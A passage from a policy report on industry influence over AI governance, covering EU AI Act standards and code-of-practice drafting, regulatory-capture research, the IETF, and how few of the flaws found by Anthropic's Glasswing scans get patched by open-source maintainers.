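Membership of the national mirror committees also matters in the formal vote, because these committees decide how each country votes. Civil society held about 4 per cent of the places on France's committee by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, and 2 of 89 on Britain's, which still takes part despite Brexit. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They have to present the position their national committee agreed, not Microsoft's,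 but they have time, standing and a good deal of influence over how the committee reaches that position.

The Linux Foundation limits each corporate group to two directors. JTC 21 would struggle to apply a similar rule, because its internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct also commits participants to keep one another's affiliations secret when they use information from a meeting, unless they have consent or the official minutes include it.

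### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The side with more participants did not always get its way. The international bodies ISO and IEC had already published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. According to one expert who worked at both the international and European levels, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

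Other experts objected that the standard did not fit the law. The standard covers how an organisation runs itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. ISO/IEC also treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what matched and depart from it elsewhere. The Commission later ruled the international standard unsuitable for the act's quality management requirement.

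This is the best-documented case of JTC 21 resisting its largest participants. The objectors could cite a law, and the Commission could refuse the finished standard. Without that backing, they would have been a minority with a different opinion about good management. The argument also delayed work on quality management by more than a year, which probably hurt small companies most, since they can't easily afford lawyers to interpret the law while they wait.

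International standards still shape much of what JTC 21 does. According to the committee's progress chart, more than a third of its projects closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Company representatives had edited six of the seven ISO/IEC texts for which the chart named an editor. Anyone who joined only at the European stage had therefore missed part of the drafting.

### The decision to speed up

By October 2025 the AI standards were late, and CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have them ready by the end of 2026. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry's outcome was positive, there would be no formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

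The last of these changes weakened outsiders most. Suppose a disability charity points out in the enquiry that a test for bias ignores wheelchair users. The usual procedure allows the committee to correct the test before the vote, but the faster one also allows it to publish the test unchanged and consider the comment later, when companies may already have built their compliance systems around the first version. Restricting the drafting group to active experts also favoured people whose employers had been able to pay for years of participation.

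CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the EU-funded stakeholder organisations, that the enquiry remained open to everyone, and that JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation in the history of European AI standards. They promised to start on the next versions immediately after publication. There was also a reasonable argument for haste, because a late standard leaves every company to guess what it will require. But the package saved time mainly at the stages where outsiders could still make changes.

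### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes, and to ensure a better balance of interests. It relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in free access to such standards.

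European Ombudsman Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for the content of the standards and for how private bodies produced them. She found this hard to reconcile with recent rulings.

In its reply, the Commission accepted a central role before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found, among other things, problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part.

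But the Commission refused to open the drafting process. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public interest that the court recognised doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. It also argued that publishing these would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. And it refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the necessary expertise.

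The argument against excluding AI developers is sound, since standards written without them might be unworkable. But it doesn't apply to the milder request that participants disclose who employs or pays them, because disclosure would exclude nobody. In a letter dated 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

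The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it meaningfully reviews the substance of finished standards, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use its powers to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

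The finding is about the Commission's conduct and doesn't settle whether JTC 21 is balanced. The public still has no list of the experts' employers, and outsiders still depend on the Commission's review to catch any bias in a standard, which is close to relying on output legitimacy.

### Paid to attend, but without a vote

The EU has long accepted that some groups need help to take part in standards work, even when it is open to them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the law on European standardisation, recognises four such kinds of interest, and the EU pays one organisation to represent each. The grants below are annual averages for all standardisation work, of which AI is a small part.

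| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21, according to the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Follows the work without being very active |
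| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These organisations can join technical discussions and comment on drafts, and the Commission consults them before it requests a standard. But they can't vote, so if every national body favours a draft, ANEC's objection on behalf of some 450 million consumers has no formal effect.

The grants total about €4.2 million a year. If a full-time expert costs €100,000 including travel, they would pay for 42 people to cover every subject from toys to batteries. Construction alone has around 600 harmonised standards. The Commission says EU funding offsets most of the organisations' costs, but also that long procedures and the expense of taking part still hold them back. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC called it a full-time job to combine everyone's feedback while participating in meetings.

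SBS's position shows that a body without a vote can still hold influence. A convenor runs the meetings, decides when to move on and judges whether there is consensus. The group that SBS leads also handles the quality management standard over which the ISO/IEC 42001 dispute arose. It is unclear how much SBS contributed to the outcome, because accounts of the dispute mention experts in general, and the Commission's view of the international standard may have been decisive.

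Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were helping to protect fundamental rights. They may well be right, since a few well-prepared people can achieve a lot in a working group where only a handful write. But no public record links any clause in an AI standard to ANEC, ETUC, ECOS or SBS. To find such a link, researchers would need successive drafts, the comments on them and the commenters' names, and confidentiality rules keep all three from the public. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to help outsiders follow the work, refers readers to their national standards body for details because ongoing projects are confidential. This secrecy makes it hard for the funded bodies to show their members what the money achieved.

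It is too early to judge from the AI standards what open participation achieved. As of February 2026, the EU had not cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act in its Official Journal.

### The proposal to replace the 2012 law

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, as well as new duties on transparency and accountability. Extending these duties to national bodies is sensible because those bodies hold the votes, though effective participation would still give these groups less than a vote.

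The proposal also sets clearer deadlines to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Shorter procedures cost less to attend. But if the bodies save time by relying on whoever is already active, as CEN and CENELEC did with the delayed AI drafts, faster work will conflict with wider participation.

Small firms' organisations gave the proposed New Standardisation Regulation a mixed reception. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards (SBS) and two allied associations welcomed that the framework for including stakeholders had broadly survived, but worried that it would confine the funded organisations to standards the Commission requests, although small firms also depend on standards that industry initiates. They also feared that paying for free public access to standards would take money from the experts they send. On 3 December, SBS's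 *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) repeated the call for stronger representation.

In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) expected the proposed revision to significantly benefit open-source organisations and communities that work on standards. Adach works for OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. Parliament and the member states can still change the text.

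### Individuals without votes at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols behind email and the web, has no national delegations and no membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list for free, and people take part as individuals, not as representatives of a country or company. The IETF publishes its drafts and keeps public archives of its mailing lists, so latecomers can read how an argument went.

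The IETF does not hold formal votes on standards. The chair of a working group looks for "rough consensus", sometimes by asking people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that a chair should ask whether the group has properly answered every technical objection, not how many people raised it. Five people can therefore prevail over a hundred if the five have found a real flaw or the hundred only repeat a preference. Under this rule, seven experts who report to the same manager and make the same argument would count no more than one.

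Companies still pay for most of the work. Cisco, Huawei and Ericsson are among the top employers of IETF document authors, according to public statistics compiled by Jari Arkko, a former IETF chair. Regular participation takes many hours a month, and the main meetings last a week and are held on several continents, so even independent-minded volunteers often need an employer to pay them. Daniel Stenberg of curl, for example, contributed to the IETF's work on a faster version of the web's basic protocol while Mozilla, which makes Firefox, employed him.

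The IETF is not much more balanced than JTC 21 in who can afford to take part. Unlike at JTC 21, though, outsiders can see the imbalance, and the IETF limits its effect on appointments. A nominating committee fills the leading posts. Its ten voting members are drawn at random from experienced volunteers, and no more than two may have the same employer. If one company employed 30 per cent of the volunteers, an unrestricted draw would give it three places on average.

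A dispute over encryption shows how rough consensus can work against a powerful industry. In 2016 a group representing large US banks asked the IETF to keep an old method of exchanging keys in TLS 1.3, then the new version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The method let banks decrypt recorded traffic on their own networks to look for fraud and faults. But it also let anyone who stole a server's key read past traffic. The working group had already dropped the method for that reason and refused to bring it back.

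The banks had money and a real problem, but they arrived late, could not answer the security objection, and were refused. Ordinary web users got the stronger protection without a delegation. However, they had wealthy allies in browser makers and large internet companies, so the case doesn't prove that scattered users can win alone. In 2018 ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, published a variant of the protocol with the feature the banks had wanted. A company that loses in one open forum can often try another, which few volunteers have the time to follow.

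Open-source maintainers would find the IETF's methods familiar, and those methods could work well for some rules around restricted AI models, such as the format of a vulnerability report or the evidence that should come with it. People could try a proposed format on real reports and see whether it saves maintainers time. It is harder to decide who gets a model first this way, because no technical test can show whether a water company in Portugal should come before a bank in Ohio, and the one that loses out could have a claim nobody can refute. Engineers can also decline to use an IETF standard they dislike, but an applicant whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns down has to accept the decision.

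## How organised interests gain influence

Large technology companies had more people and time than anyone else on the EU's AI standards committee, yet they couldn't get it to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. A count of participants measures only presence. Showing that some of them influenced the outcome more than the rest requires other evidence, and showing that their influence harmed the public requires still more.

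A body is captured when it is meant to serve a wide group but is steered towards the interests of a narrow one. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call it capture only when industry has influenced policymakers and the result goes against the public interest. Under this definition, a company that successfully lobbies for a policy has not captured policymakers if the policy is good for the public.

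### Five routes to capture

The simplest route to influence is money. An organisation that depends on a company's donations may avoid decisions the company would dislike. Good evidence of this would be that its positions shift with its funding, or that it goes quiet whenever its funder and the people it serves disagree. But companies also look for recipients who already share their views, in which case the money amplifies those views without changing anyone's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can support people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs".

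A regulator may also depend on companies for information that nobody else has. If officials repeatedly accepted false company claims that they could have checked, or if a company withheld facts that they needed, that would be a sign of capture. The innocent explanation for the dependence is that the company knows most about its own product and is telling the truth. Capture and honest expertise can also be present together. The same staffer recalled a hearing where former senior officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed useful information on cybercrime with points that suited their employer.

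When staff move between government and industry, an official may go easy on a future employer, or a former executive may favour old colleagues. To show that this happens, researchers would have to compare the decisions of officials who later joined the industry with those of similar officials who didn't. Governments also hire from industry because they need people who understand it. The European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as special envoy for industrial AI. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* reported that the EU's Ombudsman had opened an inquiry after four civil society groups complained of a conflict of interest. Snabe's job at Siemens is a reason to ask for safeguards, but it doesn't prove that any decision favoured the company.

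Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook without any payment or job offer. They may have studied with its engineers, admire its executives or consider its critics out of date. This kind of influence is the hardest to show, since officials may also agree with the industry because its argument is right. The best test is probably whether officials treat the same argument differently when it comes from an outsider.

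The last route is control of the agenda. A company that writes the first draft, or persuades officials to discuss one risk and not another, may never need to win a vote. Evidence of this would include proposals raised early by the people affected but dropped before any public discussion. However, an official may also drop a proposal because the law doesn't cover it or because nobody has worked out how to carry it out. Since the public record often begins with the first published draft, outsiders can rarely tell why a proposal was dropped.

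### Whose comments change US rules

Because US federal agencies usually invite comments on a draft rule, researchers can compare what people asked for with what changed in the final version.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 in a 2006 paper. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not. Business also had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, businesses sent over 57 per cent of the comments in the study and public interest groups sent 6 per cent.

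Those shares alone would produce lopsided results even if an agency treated every request equally. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests for changes, 570 from businesses and 60 from public interest groups, and grants one in ten from each. Businesses get 57 changes and public interest groups get six, entirely because businesses made more requests. The study's finding was stronger, since it could detect no influence from non-business comments.

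The rules in the study's sample drew fewer than 60 comments each on average, so its findings apply mainly to routine regulation that the public rarely notices. The study also can't show whether the changes did harm. A railway company that points out an impossible deadline, for example, may improve a rule for everyone.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature and reports that early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence, while later studies with more data did find it. Being cited in a final rule is poor evidence of influence. In a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, described in the same review, agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, apparently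 to build a record that would stand up in court.

### Contacts before and after the proposal

An agency may have made the main choices before it publishes a proposal. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, examined 90 rules in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited toxic air pollution from industry. They followed each rule through three stages: before the proposal, during the comment period and after the final rule.

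Before the EPA proposed a rule, industry had more than a hundred times as many recorded contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Industry also sent most of the formal comments, but by a smaller margin. A study of comments alone will therefore miss any influence companies had through those earlier contacts.

Many of those contacts were probably necessary, because an agency can't set a limit for a chemical plant without learning what the plant emits and what equipment would reduce it. But they still gave companies many more chances to explain what they wanted, and few environmental groups were there to question what the companies said.

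Courts did little to correct the imbalance. In a later article on the same 90 rules, *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, Wagner found that courts reviewed only 8 per cent of them, or about seven.

Companies can also lobby late in the process, when a White House office reviews important rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* summarises a study by Haeder and Yackee, which found that rules tended to change more when this office was lobbied more, and that the process tended to favour business. The centre campaigns for stronger regulation. Groups may also lobby hardest on rules that officials are already inclined to change, which would make lobbying look more effective than it is.

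### Whose preferences policy follows

Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in US policy. For each proposal, they estimated the views of people on middle incomes and people near the top of the income scale, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

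"Testing Theories of American Politics" found that affluent people's views and organised groups' positions each had a substantial independent effect on US government policy, while middle-income people's views had almost none. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four-fifths did.

The main criticism is that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and middle-income Americans 47 per cent. Such a small advantage is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people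 have no influence.

Gilens and Page reply that people who get what they want only because richer people also want it have no power of their own. Both sides may be right, since one is talking about outcomes and the other about power. Open-source maintainers may likewise do well as long as large companies also want flaws repaired, but be unable to get their way when the companies want something else.

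### When scattered interests win

Olson's theory predicts that large, scattered groups will usually lose to small, organised ones. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull argues that scattered groups win quite often, citing cases such as European farm policy and US drug regulation. In his view, the hard part of influencing policy is persuading officials that a demand is legitimate, and a profitable industry may find this harder than consumers do. Activists, regulators and sometimes companies form what he calls legitimacy coalitions around a public purpose, such as protecting people from harm.

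The failed sale of .org fits this account well, since campaigners had California's attorney general on their side. Trumbull's argument doesn't show that scattered groups win more often than they lose, because he studied selected cases, and groups whose interests nobody took up leave little evidence for historians.

Some statistical work also suggests that allies help. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported that US agencies change rules in response to comments, especially when these come from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that coalitions succeeded more often when more members of Congress backed them, but that those members disproportionately supported business-led coalitions.

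In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss object that people diagnose capture too readily. They want anyone who alleges it to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest requires, in a way that others can challenge.
2. Show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to cause it.

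Most accusations of capture get no further than the second step. Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture, where special interests make regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. A captured body may therefore be worth keeping and repairing.

A standard that requires evidence of industry's intentions is right for a claim that capture has happened, but too strict as a condition for taking precautions, since those intentions are rarely on record. A charity, for example, can require a second signature on cheques without proof that its treasurer steals.

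### What experts and comments reveal about AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly about the United States. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none was working for a company developing general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

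| Way of influencing policy | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Managing information, for example by withholding it | 9 |
| Status as technical experts or prominent executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

Most of the 17 experts didn't think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak rules than about the strict rules that shut out competitors in the classic theory of capture. The counts show which routes to influence the experts thought of, not how often companies used them or succeeded. Leaving out company employees made it easier for the experts to speak frankly, but it also excluded the people who knew most about what companies were trying to do.

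The interviews took place before restricted access to frontier models became a major issue. In a newer study that covers more material, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms, most often attempts to shape the debate and ways of avoiding or disputing existing law. They consider the situation an emergency. Their count documents many attempts at influence, but an attempt meets neither of the last two parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard without evidence of what it changed.

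Tran and colleagues tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence by analysing 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and university comments cited research articles about eight times as often. They found little evidence that industry gains control through the information it provides in public comments alone.

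Citations are an incomplete measure, however, because a company that describes how its own model behaves may supply the information officials depend on without citing anything. Companies can also provide this information in private meetings, which a study of public comments can't capture.

The team started with 13,698 submissions and excluded those under two pages, because short comments seldom contain much substance. Individuals had written 8,327 of the excluded comments, about 60 per cent of all submissions. Many people evidently will write to the government about AI, so their absence is only part of the problem. But Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, which found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and short comments from individuals rarely have either.

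### Drafting the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply. The European Commission invited outsiders to help write the code, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting through four working groups.

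Model providers also had separate workshops with the experts in charge. The first took place on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified the separate workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to providers, and promised to share summary minutes with all participants. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act itself gives providers the leading role and everyone else a supporting one.

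Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, used interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers to compare the provider workshops with the larger meetings. Of nearly 400 approved organisations, a little over 30 were invited to the provider workshops, 15 of them American companies. In the larger meetings, the others submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones to put to the chairs, but couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. Sources said they never received the promised minutes. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

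*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of provider-only workshops. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but their numbers mattered less because most of them had little chance to speak.

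The drafts changed in ways that large companies had asked for. Fortune (2025) compared how the drafts treated risks to democracy and equality, and Corporate Europe Observatory also looked at copyright.

| Subject | First and second drafts, November and December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | A systemic risk, which providers must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" |
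| Threats to democracy, such as election interference | A systemic risk | A risk "for potential consideration" |
| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | Providers carry out checks on the datasets | Providers make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |

In confidential papers on the second draft, Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to argue for making discrimination an optional risk, so they had either coordinated or worked from a common text. Their request came before the change but didn't necessarily cause it, because other pressures also favoured it. The Commission had made competitiveness a priority, and US Vice President JD Vance had attacked European technology rules in a speech in February. The US government's letter criticising the code arrived in April, too late to influence the third draft. Company lobbying probably contributed, but nobody outside the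 drafting team can say how much.

Providers also had an advantage because they could refuse to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that some officials had come to measure the code's success by whether large companies signed it, which let those companies threaten to refuse. They also wrote that a few leading US firms had exclusive access to the latest text near the end of the drafting process.

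The final code appeared on 10 July 2025. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators in Parliament, credited lawmakers with securing important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. But he and four colleagues objected that public transparency measures had been removed at the last minute and that the Commission hadn't consulted Parliament on the final changes, although most providers had reportedly seen the full text. An industry association thought the code was still too prescriptive, and Meta refused to sign. By early 2026, 24 providers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

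The companies therefore won a good deal, then lost some of it after lawmakers objected in public. Presence and access were clearly unequal, and influence on the third draft probably was too. Whether this harmed the public is disputed, because people disagree about whether a model provider or the business that uses the model should test for discrimination. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) described the process as transparent and inclusive enough for other governments to learn from, but also reported complaints that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

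Outsiders could still challenge the code after publication. A member of the European Parliament complained that it seemed to excuse providers, in some circumstances, from an AI Act duty to keep information on energy use. The Commission answered that it could only judge the code as a whole. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), the inquiry ended in October 2026 with non-binding encouragement to the Commission.

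### Applying this to a private access programme

These studies mostly examine governments, which leave records, so researchers could compare a proposed rule with the final one, or the second draft of the EU code with the third. Anthropic published criteria for Project Glasswing in stages, but it did not publish drafts, comments from outsiders or a list of the organisations it turned away. OpenAI's restricted tiers are no easier to study. Researchers can't use studies of US pollution rules to estimate how much lobbying improves an applicant's chances with either company.

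Reports that organisations privately lobbied Anthropic before June are evidence that some groups made their case to the company and others didn't, but they don't show whether lobbying affected admission. Suppose Anthropic admitted 60 of 100 organisations that lobbied and 20 of 100 that didn't. Lobbying might have worked, or the organisations that lobbied might have run more important systems and deserved admission anyway. To find out, a researcher would have to compare applicants that lobbied with applicants that didn't but had a similar number of people at risk, and only Anthropic has that information.

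It is also unclear whether anyone can capture an AI developer in the usual sense. A company that sells a product may choose its customers, and a bank that persuades it to grant access early has not corrupted a public office. The idea fits better where a company says it is acting for everyone's security, as Anthropic does with Glasswing, because people can then judge its choices against that purpose. It also fits the US officials who help to review applications and foundations that claim to serve open source as a whole.

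All five routes to influence are at least open at Akrites. Member companies pay its fees, lend its engineers and find many of the flaws it handles. Those engineers are likely to share the habits of corporate security teams, and whoever decides which packages count as critical sets the agenda. A project that repairs software needs money, engineers and reports of flaws, so each of these facts has an innocent explanation. The same is true of the corporate seats on the Linux Foundation's board, which show who has power but not how they use it.

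The most useful evidence of whose interests Akrites serves would be a series of decisions on issues where companies and maintainers want different things, such as how fast to send reports. These would be more informative than its list of members. Cases in which everyone wanted the same flaw repaired would provide almost no evidence, however many there were.

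## Whether the benefits reach people who had no seat

Anthropic defends Glasswing by its results, and Akrites' founders want their project judged the same way. For someone with no seat in either, the result that matters is a repaired program on their own machine. A model can find the flaw in hours, but most of the later work falls on people who don't work for AI developers.

### From a finding to a repaired machine

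Anthropic's scans of open-source software are the easiest to track, because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of them. A Claude model flags a possible flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for every finding.

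| Stage | Who does the work | Count on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaw | Claude models | 37,966 |
| Outside review | Security firms | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 confirmed |
| Report to the maintainer | Anthropic and the firms | 5,087 in 680 projects (1,862 after review, 3,225 sent directly) |
| Reply | Maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patch | Maintainers | 629 |
| Installation | Software distributors, companies and users | No count |

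The numbers fall most sharply where people take over from the model. The firms had reviewed about 17 per cent of the candidates, and Anthropic says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Maintainers themselves then have to check the 3,225 unreviewed reports.

The missing final count, of patches actually installed, matters most to users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The library has been patched, but a device remains vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the new version in an update and the device installs it. Anthropic warns that a patch on its dashboard may not be widely installed.

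Companies that repair their own code move much faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic reported on 22 May that businesses had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks since it launched its Claude Security product. By the same date, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said this was largely because open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers, who have to work through coordinated disclosure.

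### Why the repair counts differ

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, mostly in their own software. Outsiders cannot tell how many they repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco can patch its own products without the repair appearing in Anthropic's figures.

The best-known repair rates concern open-source software. In the Linux Foundation's June announcement of Akrites, the security firm Endor Labs stated that fewer than 5 per cent of the thousands of validated flaws had been patched. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, its public list of findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault,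 2026) added that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. A post on an Openwall mailing list (2026) preserves the dashboard's totals from May.

| Date | Repaired | Out of | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 75 | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 14% | Anthropic |
| 22 May | 97 | 1,596 flaws of any severity reported to maintainers | 6% | Openwall |
| June | Not given | "Thousands" of validated flaws | Under 5% | Linux Foundation |
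| 2 November | 217 | 5,083 ledger entries, fixed or reported | 4% | Poireault |
| 2 November | 629 | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 12% | Anthropic |

Endor Labs' figure and Anthropic's 14 per cent could describe the same patches. By 22 May reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of the flaws that the model rated as serious, and 75 patches would be 4.7 per cent of that total. But Anthropic had told maintainers about only some of those flaws, and maintainers couldn't repair the ones they hadn't heard of. The lower percentage covers the whole effort, including Anthropic's own delays, so the higher one is a better measure of how maintainers responded.

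The two November figures come from different parts of Anthropic's website. VulnCheck counted ledger entries with the status "fixed". The dashboard counts every reported flaw that has since been patched, even if the maintainer never replied. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between early September and November. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's total rose by 208 from the 421 reported in Garrity's earlier analysis for VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

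The figure of 217 is probably too low, because VulnCheck's own list has 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. But outsiders can't check the 412 patches that are included in the dashboard's total but not marked "fixed" in the ledger.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck instead took the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Duplicates of Anthropic's own findings are hardly better for maintainers, since Anthropic admits that it had already reported many of them, so some projects received reports of the same flaw from Anthropic more than once.

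The companies behind these counts all have a commercial interest in them. Anthropic sells the model. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Endor Labs quoted its 5 per cent figure while launching a service that sells patches.

### Why so few reports lead to a patch

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allows for a fix, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the model was adding work for people who already had too much.

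By November the 90-day period had long expired for the May reports. The share of reported flaws patched had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without a known patch had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over that time Anthropic's total grew by about 150 reports a week, and patches by about 23. At that pace the backlog would take almost four years to clear, even if no new reports arrived.

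However, part of the backlog will never need a patch. Anthropic claims on its dashboard that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings were real, but that figure includes flaws already reported by others and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach the code. It also excludes findings the firms didn't review. Garrity found that 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

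Maintainers also gave lower severity ratings than Claude. Among the findings that both had rated by September, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical and maintainers 51.3 per cent. Maintainers may underrate some flaws in their own work, but they know better which code is exposed to attack. A volunteer who leaves a trivial flaw for later lowers the repair rate without failing anyone.

The number of attacks doesn't show how much the repairs achieved. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. That may be right, but attacks would also be rare if the repairs had arrived in time.

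### What the reports cost maintainers

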